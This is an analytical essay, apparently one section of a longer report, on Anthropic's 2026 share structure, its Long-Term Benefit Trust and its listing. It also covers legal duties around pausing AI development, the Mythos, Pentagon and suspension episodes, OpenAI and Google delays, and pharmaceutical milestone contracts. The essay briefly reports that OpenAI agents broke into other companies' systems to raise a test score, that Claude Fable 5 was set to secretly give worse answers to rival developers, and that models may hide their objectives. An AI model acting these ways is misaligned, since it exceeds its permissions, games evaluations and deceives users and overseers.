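Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has set terms like these for it. Its protection comes from how it divides votes. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to develop or release a model, and a seven-seat board oversees them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, three of which exist only to give certain people votes.

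| Holder | Share class | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees | One Class T share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| The seven founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Most of the founders must agree on how to vote |
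| Employees other than the founders | Class E | Votes on a few specified matters | They lose the shares if they join a rival |
| Public shareholders | Class A | The other 49.9% of general votes | The founders can outvote them |
| Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Class N | No votes, except where the law requires them | They can sell to outsiders, who then get votes |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells, and even if they give away nearly all their own stock. If they can't agree among themselves, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share never expires.

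If Amodei ordered a pause, outside shareholders couldn't vote him out. Anthropic tells them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Investors seem willing to accept that. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

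The structure is less helpful if the Trust thinks Anthropic should pause and Amodei doesn't want to. The trustees can't give him an order. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They would need directors willing to overrule or dismiss a founder, so they would have to persuade the ones they had chosen or replace them. If the directors did dismiss him, the staff might want to leave with him, as OpenAI's did.

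Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board for the first time on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's choices, resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. His seat was still empty in late October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force in early October let the chief executive break ties. So for at least five months, the Trust had a majority of the seats but only half of the sitting directors, and Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided a tied vote on a pause unless he had a conflict of interest.

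Anthropic amended its charter again for the listing, so anyone relying on the Trust should check whether the tie-break still applies and who now holds the seventh seat.

### How others can overrule or change the Trust

The Trust can't freely choose all four of its directors, because one is a "designated" director. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of the employees. Phoenix New Media's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report (2026) describes this as the board's check on the Trust.

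If the whole board opposed a pause that the trustees wanted, the trustees could replace three directors at once. The founders' three directors would remain, so the designated director would have the deciding vote. If the nominating committee objected to a replacement, Anthropic's employees would in effect decide whether the company paused. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

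Employees could support or oppose a pause. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and they may understand the evidence better than any outside shareholder. They also own stock, and a pause might cut its value. OpenAI's staff faced a similar conflict in 2023, but they had no formal vote.

Trustees can have conflicts of interest too, although they own no stake in the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason not to anger its managers, and barring trustees from company jobs for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove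 that reason.

The Trust's members choose their own successors. By late October there were four: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter in a dispute over ambiguous test results, when the trustees would have to decide whether to believe the company's own scientists. They wouldn't decide whether Anthropic trains its next model, but under its safety framework they can demand an outside review of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly makes up for their lack of expertise.

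Before the listing, critics worried more that investors could abolish the Trust. The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

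Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October, so lawyers can now check who may amend it and by what vote. If the agreement counts general votes, public shareholders can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, who hold 50.1%. The founders couldn't reach a supermajority alone, but they could probably block one. These limits would be different if the agreement gave each class of shares its own vote.

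The balance will shift as founders leave. Once their special share lapses, public shareholders will elect three directors and the Trust will still elect four. The Trust would then have a secure majority as long as it kept its seats filled and the staff didn't reject its choice for the designated seat.

### What directors may sacrifice, and who can sue

Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

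The law lets directors pause but rarely requires them to. A court will generally uphold their choice if they were informed, had no personal conflict, and didn't decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock doesn't usually count as a conflict by itself. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months because tests showed that it could help terrorists, and the company lost the $83 billion in value estimated in the previous section, a court would almost certainly uphold the delay. It might well uphold a decision to release the model too, as long as the directors had studied the danger and could give reasons.

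Directors of an ordinary company already have much of this freedom, because they can argue that avoiding a disaster protects profits in the long run. The extra protection matters when a pause would never pay for itself. If a rival were certain to release an equally dangerous model and keep the customers, directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify the loss to shareholders, while Anthropic's directors could defend it as a cost of their public purpose.

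Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares in a private company, or shares worth at least $2 million in a listed one. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 2% was worth $19.3 billion. Since the listing, anyone with about 24,100 shares, valued at the offer price, can sue.

The lower threshold makes it easier for shareholders on either side to sue. A hedge fund could argue that a pause sacrificed too much profit, and a group of safety-minded shareholders could argue that the directors had ignored a catastrophic risk. Neither would find it easy to win. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model couldn't sue under this law unless they also owned enough shares, though they might have a claim under ordinary liability law.

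Delaware law also lets a public benefit corporation give up that status if its board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves, unless its charter requires more. The founders hold that majority. Directors chosen by the Trust could refuse to propose the change, which is another reason the empty seat matters.

### What a listed company has to say about a delay

American securities law requires companies to report certain events within four business days, but it doesn't require them to announce every safety problem on the day they find it. They must report the early end of a major contract or a default that lets a lender demand early repayment of a large debt, but a delayed product isn't on the list. A pause that broke a loan covenant might therefore become public when the company reported the default.

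Anthropic may have to disclose a delay to investors. Nasdaq, where its shares trade, generally requires companies to promptly disclose information expected to affect the share price. Quarterly reports must also discuss known developments that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on results. A six-month delay to a flagship model would probably trigger both requirements, while a two-week delay for more testing might trigger neither.

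A company also can't mislead investors with half-truths. If Amodei told analysts that the next model was on schedule when the safety team had already stopped it, investors who bought shares relying on his remark could sue. He could lawfully decline to discuss launch dates, at least until another rule required disclosure. This gives a company that takes pausing seriously a good reason not to promise dates.

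Keeping a pause secret would also stop many Anthropic employees from selling shares, because those who know about an important delay can't lawfully sell until the public knows too. The longer Anthropic kept the secret, the longer they would be unable to sell.

The rules are strictest for a prospectus, because buyers can sue over a materially misleading one even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. If the company made that decision before the listing, a buyer might argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. The buyer would also have to show that the delay was important to investors, which would be hard if it didn't hold up sales or research.

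### How the prospectus treats mission and profit

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance their interests against other people's. It also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out two warnings that would bear on a decision to pause. The first is that Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. The second is that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

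These warnings give directors some legal cover, because an investor who bought shares after reading them would have trouble claiming that a safety delay came as a surprise. The claim becomes weaker the more plainly the company warns that it may hold back a profitable model.

But the prospectus also gives investors reasons to expect Anthropic to move fast. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. By his account, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve its successors, and Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If this research succeeds, it could trigger the company's remaining promise to delay, so investors have bought into a plan that may require a pause.

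Mowshowitz also concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay its next pretraining run. The prospectus evidently understated Anthropic's willingness to slow down on its own, at least for six weeks.

### What going public changes

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a listing adds pressure. Anthropic must now report results every quarter, so analysts can treat a delayed model as a missed target and a cautious release as poor management. The essay, which appeared before Anthropic published its share structure, also predicted that activist shareholders would force votes. They can still campaign, but the founders' share prevents them from winning a general vote while the founders agree.

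According to the essay, a listing also brings disclosure. Outsiders had been asking for the trust agreement since 2023, but Anthropic published it only when it filed to list. Disclosure can change what a company does. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it mentioned deep in a 319-page document that the model would secretly give worse answers to people developing rival systems. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. But disclosure can have this effect only when it covers the relevant decision, and a decision to skip a pause might never appear in a document that outsiders can read.

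The company also keeps the money it raised from the listing, because shareholders who dislike a pause can only sell their shares to someone else. Index funds may not sell at all, because they hold whatever is in the index. The essay fairly describes them as savers with no say over the company's risks, but owners who never sell in protest also make a pause easier.

For the next year or two, Anthropic's reserve probably increases its freedom to pause more than quarterly scrutiny reduces it. The company doesn't need new investors, and its current investors can't remove the people who would order a pause. If it spends the reserve and has to sell shares again, buyers will be able to demand a say in return or refuse to buy while a model is on hold.

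Before the listing, employees learned only every few months what their stock was worth, when Anthropic raised money or arranged a sale. Now they would see the same day how much a pause had lowered its value, and several of Anthropic's largest investors could offer them jobs.

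## What companies did when safety and revenue conflicted

As far as outsiders know, no leading AI company has ever taken an established, profitable model off sale for months because it was too dangerous. The closest cases involve Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause, sold one model only to chosen customers and refused a military contract. In June 2026, a government order also kept its two best models off the market for 18 days. OpenAI and Google have delayed some products and hurried others. Most of the delays cost the companies little money, which is probably one reason they happened.

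### Why Anthropic dropped its pause promise

On 24 February 2026, twelve days after announcing a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic published a policy that dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The company and its critics have offered four explanations for the change.

Competition is the pressure Anthropic stresses most. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also reported. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he said Anthropic had hoped its promise would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had happened. He also said that if Anthropic stopped training while others carried on, it would lose its credibility on the risks.

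The new policy partly fits this account, because Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models when it is clearly ahead. But the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a careless rival caught up, so the account doesn't fully explain why Anthropic removed the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives a possible reason. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own model added little to the existing danger, and it would have been tempted to argue this even when it wasn't true.

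The second explanation is that the old rules didn't work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said they pressured staff to understate what models could do, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might force the company to stop. He also thought Anthropic couldn't meet the next security targets in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They disliked the change at first, but decided that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would break.

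This explanation has more to do with money than it first appears, because a rule that calls for a pause of several years is unworkable only for a company that won't pause that long. Karnofsky has been open about weighing safety measures against their commercial cost. He says he doesn't value the profits for their own sake, but fears that rules with high costs and small benefits will provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

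Critics suspect plainer financial motives. Anthropic's founders stood to make billions from a listing, and Karnofsky is married to one of them, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Transformer reported that current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in the week of the change. Neither these facts nor any public document shows that an investor asked for the new policy. The investors in the February round agreed to invest while the old promise still stood, though Anthropic may have told them what was coming. Investors may not have needed to ask, because executives who planned to raise tens of billions more could work out for themselves that a duty to pause might deter buyers.

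The last explanation, suggested by the timing, is government pressure. That same week, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to lift its limits on military use of Claude. But his demand concerned surveillance and weapons, so dropping a pause promise would not have met it. Amodei refused the demand two days after the new policy came out, and Karnofsky had wanted the change much sooner. Anthropic had counted on a law that would bind its rivals too, and the government's failure to enact one probably mattered more than its threat.

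Anthropic's internal records could separate these explanations:

| Main reason | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Competition | Board papers that compare rivals' progress and safeguards, and early drafts that keep the promise for times when Anthropic is ahead |
| Unworkable rules | Complaints from staff about the tests and security targets, dated well before the funding talks |
| Investors and revenue | Investors' questions about pauses, forecasts of what one would cost, or drafts that became weaker as the talks went on |
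| Government | Officials' objections to the pause promise itself |

Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or stop development across the industry and to check that each company was complying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

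Signing a statement requires no sacrifice from a company, and Anthropic made its June proposal only days after confidentially filing for its listing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who saw the proposal as a business strategy to turn regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while Anthropic kept racing to build it.

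The six-week pretraining delay that Amodei announced in November is stronger evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals. It also weakens the argument from competition, since a company can evidently make some delays alone even in a close race.

Competition and unreachable security targets are probably enough to explain the February decision, even if no investor intervened. But a company that falls behind loses sales as well as influence, so even a sincere argument about competition is partly about revenue.

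### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, saying that it was too good at finding software flaws. Attackers could exploit such flaws before anyone repaired them. Selected partners got access first. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Fable 5 as having the same underlying abilities as Mythos Preview, with more safeguards.

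Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Its run-rate revenue rose from just over $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Investors, including Amazon and Google, promised it tens of billions of dollars more in the same period.

Given those figures, it seems unlikely that the limit did serious commercial damage, but it may still have cost Anthropic some revenue. The company more than doubled its revenue, and might have tripled it if Mythos had been on general sale. An investor with access to the company could make a better estimate from the orders Anthropic turned away and the prices those customers offered.

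The limit may even have helped sales. Calling a model too powerful to release advertises the company that built it, and businesses that feared attacks by similar models had a new reason to buy AI to defend themselves. The sceptics in *Scientific American* also pointed to Mythos. Yet Anthropic continued to limit the less restricted version to approved users after Fable went on sale, when it had presumably already gained most of the benefit from the publicity, which fits a real safety concern better than a marketing plan.

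Scarce computing power could also have contributed to the decision to limit access to Mythos. Anthropic was short of chips at the time, and Fable seems to have been expensive to run, since the company included it in subscriptions only until 22 June, after which users would need to buy credits. No public evidence shows that a chip shortage decided who got Mythos, but a shortage would have made limiting access much cheaper for Anthropic.

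Suppose Larkfield has enough chips to serve 100 customers, who each pay $100,000 a month for its old model. Its new model needs twice as many chips per customer and sells for twice the price. If Larkfield moved every chip to the new model, it would serve 50 customers at $200,000 each and still take in $10 million a month. Holding the new model back for two months would cost it nothing unless more chips arrived or customers left for a rival during that time.

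Anthropic has since ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Once the chips arrive, holding back a model could leave some of them idle and would cost the company far more than it did in April.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The Pentagon awarded contracts worth $200 million to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. By February 2026 it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors as well.

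Anthropic refused to sell Claude for certain purposes but kept selling it to everyone else. The refusal still tested whether Anthropic would give up money for a principle. In one way it was a harder test than holding back Mythos, because Anthropic could decide how long to do that but couldn't know how many customers the government would scare away.

Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nolan adds that the company expected some customers to delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

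Both statements were forecasts, and Anthropic had reasons to make them pessimistic. It wanted to show the court serious harm, and companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began. Even if Anthropic had lost $200 million of military work in that quarter alone, that would have been less than 2% of its revenue. It could have lost more revenue from commercial customers, but nobody outside the company can tell how much when total revenue is growing so fast.

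The courts haven't settled the matter. In August, a federal judge largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into the company without waiting for the outcome.

Transformer found it ironic that Anthropic refused the Pentagon in the same week that it gave up its pause promise. The different stakes make the two decisions easier to reconcile. Anthropic risked part of its revenue by refusing the Pentagon, but it kept building better models. A long pause would have put its whole position in the industry at risk.

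### Eighteen days without the best models

The June 2026 suspension is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a company has to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it shut both off for everyone because of the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). eWeek reported that the White House had given the company 90 minutes.

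In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Open Source For You's *Claude Models Restored As OpenAI Bends To Gated White House Previews* reports that Fable came back for everyone, with stronger filters that pass dangerous coding requests to older models. But Mythos stayed limited to American organisations the government had approved.

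Anthropic didn't choose this withdrawal. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. The episode therefore shows how a withdrawal affected the business, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would withdraw a model on its own.

The suspension immediately frustrated customers, especially cybersecurity and technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Some were waiting for wider access to Mythos when it became unavailable.

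The suspension had no visible effect on revenue. Beforehand, Anthropic had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, The AI Daily Brief reported. It took in $11.6 billion and made $974 million, according to Nolan, even though its best models were unavailable for the last 18 days of the quarter.

Beating a forecast doesn't prove that the suspension cost Anthropic nothing, because the forecast may have been cautious. There were also good reasons to expect a small loss. Customers had used the new models for only three days, so few could have come to depend on them, and the older Claude models stayed on sale. For the first ten days of the suspension, subscribers wouldn't have been paying extra for the new models anyway.

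Growth did slow in the following quarter, to 47% from 144%, which is when any damage from customers seeing Anthropic as an unreliable supplier might have appeared. Mowshowitz instead blames an impressive new OpenAI model, disappointment with several Claude models and complaints about how long Anthropic kept Fable users' data. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

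To find any lasting effect of the suspension, Anthropic would have to compare customers who had started using Fable before 12 June with similar customers who hadn't. If the first group's spending grew more slowly afterwards, the suspension probably did some harm. The company could easily afford the loss even if the suspension cut third-quarter revenue by 5%, or about $0.9 billion.

Investors worried most about Anthropic's public listing. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, pointed out that the government could now shut down the company's products. To measure the damage, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after it went public. Its middle estimate rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion because SpaceX had just listed at a very high price, but its low estimate fell from $750 billion to $627 billion because of the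 suspension.

FutureSearch also expected Fable to return around 22 July, but thought it might take until the following January. It returned three weeks before the July date, so investors never had to value a long suspension. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reported that by early September, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion or more on its first day of trading. That proved too hopeful, but the company still listed at $83 a share, or $1.5 trillion in all (Anthropic, 2026). By then Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus that similar orders could follow, but they apparently thought the growth was worth the risk.

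Nothing public suggests that Google or Amazon withheld an instalment over the suspension, or that a lender declared a breach. The suspension lasted eighteen days, which was probably too short to make Anthropic miss an annual revenue target.

This episode supports the view that a company can miss a few weeks' sales of a new model without much harm. It is much weaker evidence that a company could withdraw a model that customers have built their businesses around. It also differs from a voluntary pause, because a company that chooses to pause can't tell customers that the law left it no choice. Rivals had less chance than usual to take advantage, because OpenAI released its own next flagship as a restricted preview under White House supervision.

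In the settlement, Anthropic promised to let the government test new models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards. Some of Anthropic's largest investors would therefore help design a scale that could one day decide whether a model must come off the market.

### What OpenAI and Google did

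OpenAI has twice faced well-documented complaints that it rushed its safety tests. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model would pass. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

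The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may be partly true, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, which may rush a company even without pressure from investors. The article did not claim that an investor had demanded a release date.

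In July 2025 OpenAI also postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. It wanted to run more safety tests first, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were public. It released the model on 5 August, less than a month later. The model was free, so the delay cost OpenAI no direct sales.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate images, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4% the following Monday but had recovered by the end of April. Google didn't begin to bring the feature back until late August, so investors had probably reacted to the embarrassing mistake rather than the loss of the feature. The images were offensive, but they weren't dangerous in the way that safety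 frameworks describe.

The clearest case of a company stopping its training followed an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company's agents broke into the systems of two other AI companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ChatGPT stayed on sale, so the pause had no direct effect on revenue. Its cost would depend on how long the chips stood idle and how much it delayed the next model, which outsiders don't know.

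Pauses like this one are hard to rely on because they begin only after something has gone wrong. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could check, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The critic also said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

OpenAI has also fallen short of its financial plans. In February 2026 it cut its target for computing spending through 2030 from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, Transformer reported, while telling investors to expect more than $280 billion in annualized revenue by that year. By the autumn, its quarterly results were below its projections. Shortfalls like these give a company good reason to hurry its next release.

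But no public evidence shows that OpenAI cut its testing because it missed a revenue target, and the July pause could instead have caused the miss by delaying products that would have brought in money. Someone with inside access could check by listing the dates when each model finished training, went to testers and went on sale. If testing periods shortened after bad quarters but not after good ones, revenue pressure would be the likely reason.

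### The delays nobody sees

Companies choose most of their own delays, and they are more likely to choose cheap ones. Each of the main cases had something that kept its cost down:

| What stopped | For how long | What kept the cost down |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos Preview | About two months | Anthropic could use its scarce chips for other models |
| All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | The models were three days old, and older ones stayed on sale |
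| OpenAI's downloadable model | Under a month | OpenAI was giving it away |
| Gemini's pictures of people | About six months | It was one feature of a larger product |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Research and sales continue |

An outsider who averaged the costs in these cases would underestimate the cost of a serious pause. Suppose Larkfield's safety team asks to delay ten launches. Eight of the delays would cost $100,000 each, and the other two $20 million each. Larkfield agrees to the eight and refuses the two. Outsiders see only the eight delays that happened, so they put the average cost at $100,000 and conclude that Larkfield takes safety seriously and can afford to. The average for all ten requests was about $4.1 million.

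The June suspension partly avoids this problem because the government chose the timing without regard to what it would cost Anthropic. That makes it better evidence than the voluntary delays, even though the models were new.

The public record also leaves out some restraint. If a company hasn't announced a launch date, it can spend an extra month on tests without anyone noticing. It may also decide against a dangerous way of training a model and never mention the decision. Reporters are more likely to hear about rushed tests, because unhappy employees tell them. So the record could make a company look either more careful or more reckless than it is.

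Companies benefit more from restraint when the public hears about it. Mythos brought Anthropic attention, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed customers and recruits what it stood for. A delay that nobody hears about brings none of these benefits, but the company still loses time. If managers care about revenue, they will tend to prefer caution that attracts publicity, and the most useful safety work may be too technical or too secret to attract any.

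Anthropic's Risk Reports fill part of the gap, because the company must explain in them why it went ahead with a model. Williams and Freund say no other leading developer does this in a structured way, but they note that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Amodei has promised to let in outside evaluators, who could look at the requests for delay that managers refused.

An investor can ask for the same information before signing. For each model from the past two years, the company should be able to say how much extra time its safety staff requested, how much they got, and how much revenue it expected to lose by waiting. If it has granted only requests that would lose it little revenue, it hasn't yet shown that it would grant one that would lose it a lot.

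## How drug companies' contracts handle safety delays

Drug companies have for decades raised money while safety results were still uncertain. Several contracts are public, and courts have ruled on some of them. In the two biggest disputes over late products, the people waiting for a milestone payment bore the risk of a delay made in good faith, and could recover money only by proving the other side had misbehaved.

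### How a drug gets its money in stages

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the drug is safe, phase 2 tests for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it on a much larger group of patients. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. Most drugs fail during this process, so investors rarely pay for all of it in advance.

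A small company often licenses its drug to a larger one. The larger company pays an initial sum at signing, more when the drug reaches certain milestones (a good trial result, approval, a level of sales), and then a percentage of sales. A company that buys another outright can also defer part of the price until milestones are met. Lawyers call the deferred part an earnout, or a contingent value right (CVR) if shareholders receive it as a security. Cleary Gottlieb's *Contingent Value Rights in Pharma Deals* explains that these contracts set out the milestones in detail and often require the buyer to make a defined level of effort to reach them.

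Small drug companies also borrow. A lender may hold back part of the loan until a trial succeeds or the FDA approves the drug. It may also require the company to keep a minimum cash balance or, once the drug is on sale, to earn a minimum revenue.

Suppose Merrow, an invented company with one drug, has $60 million and spends $5 million a month. A partner will pay it $50 million when the FDA approves the drug. A lender has already given it a $40 million loan and will lend another $20 million if approval comes by the end of next year. The lender requires Merrow to keep at least $30 million in cash. Then a patient dies, and the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial until Merrow answers its safety questions. The hold lasts nine months.

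The partner's payment has no deadline, so it arrives nine months late. Merrow loses the extra $20 million loan if approval slips past the end of next year. The cash covenant becomes a problem first. After six months Merrow is down to $30 million, and the lender can demand repayment if it spends any more. If Merrow can cut its spending to $3 million a month while the trial is stopped, it has ten months instead of six, which is long enough to outlast the delay.

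The sums would be the same if Merrow had stopped the trial before the FDA ordered it to. Its legal position might be worse, though. A partner can hardly blame Merrow for obeying the FDA, but it could argue that a voluntary stop broke Merrow's promise to develop the drug diligently.

If Merrow took an approved drug off the market, it would need a waiver, as Larkfield did when it withdrew its model. An ordinary minimum-revenue covenant applies regardless of why sales stopped.

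### The Celgene payment that expired

Bristol Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019. For each Celgene share, it paid one of its own shares, $50 in cash and one CVR. Bristol-Myers Squibb's *Contingent Value Rights Agreement* (2019) promised $9 per CVR if the FDA approved three drugs on time:

| Drug | Disease | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ozanimod | Multiple sclerosis | 31 December 2020 |
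| Liso-cel, later sold as Breyanzi | A type of lymphoma | 31 December 2020 |
| Ide-cel | Multiple myeloma | 31 March 2021 |

The holders would receive about $6.4 billion if all three approvals came on time, and nothing if any was late. The contract ended automatically at 12:01 a.m. on the day after a missed deadline.

Ozanimod met its deadline, but liso-cel was late because the FDA had found problems at two of the sites where Bristol Myers planned to make it, BioPharma Dive reported. The FDA approved liso-cel on 5 February 2021, 36 days late. It approved ide-cel that March, within its deadline, but by then the CVRs had been worthless for almost three months.

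The contract required Bristol Myers to use "Diligent Efforts" to get the approvals, defined as the effort a company would normally make for a similar product, taking into account factors that included safety, competition and profitability. Bristol Myers could therefore take extra time over a real safety concern without breaking its promise. But the deadline would not move, so the holders bore the cost of any delay, including one that protected patients.

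The terms also gave Bristol Myers a motive to be late, because a few weeks' delay would cost it a few weeks' sales of one drug and save it $6.4 billion. Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024) reports that the holders accused the company of acting on that motive by being slow to send the FDA critical information and to prepare its plants for inspection. Bristol Myers Squibb (2021) said that inspectors visited an outside supplier's plant from 3 to 10 December 2020, and that it and the supplier answered the inspectors' observations within eight days.

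Nearly six years later, no court has decided whether Bristol Myers tried hard enough. The holders' trustee, UMB Bank, sued in June 2021. In September 2024 a judge dismissed the case because the holders hadn't appointed the bank properly, so the bank filed a second suit. In December 2025 the judge let the second suit go ahead, including a claim about Bristol Myers removing the CVRs from the stock exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). The Second Circuit's *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) revived the first suit in August, holding that the bank could sue, partly because Bristol Myers had itself accepted the bank as trustee.

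An appeals court ruled against holders who sued separately for securities fraud, finding that they hadn't adequately alleged that the company meant to deceive them, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025) reports.

A promise of diligent effort is therefore a poor substitute for a clear rule about delays. The holders could wait for a court to rule, but an AI company that lost an installment of its funding during a pause might need the money within months.

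### What the Auris ruling says about safety

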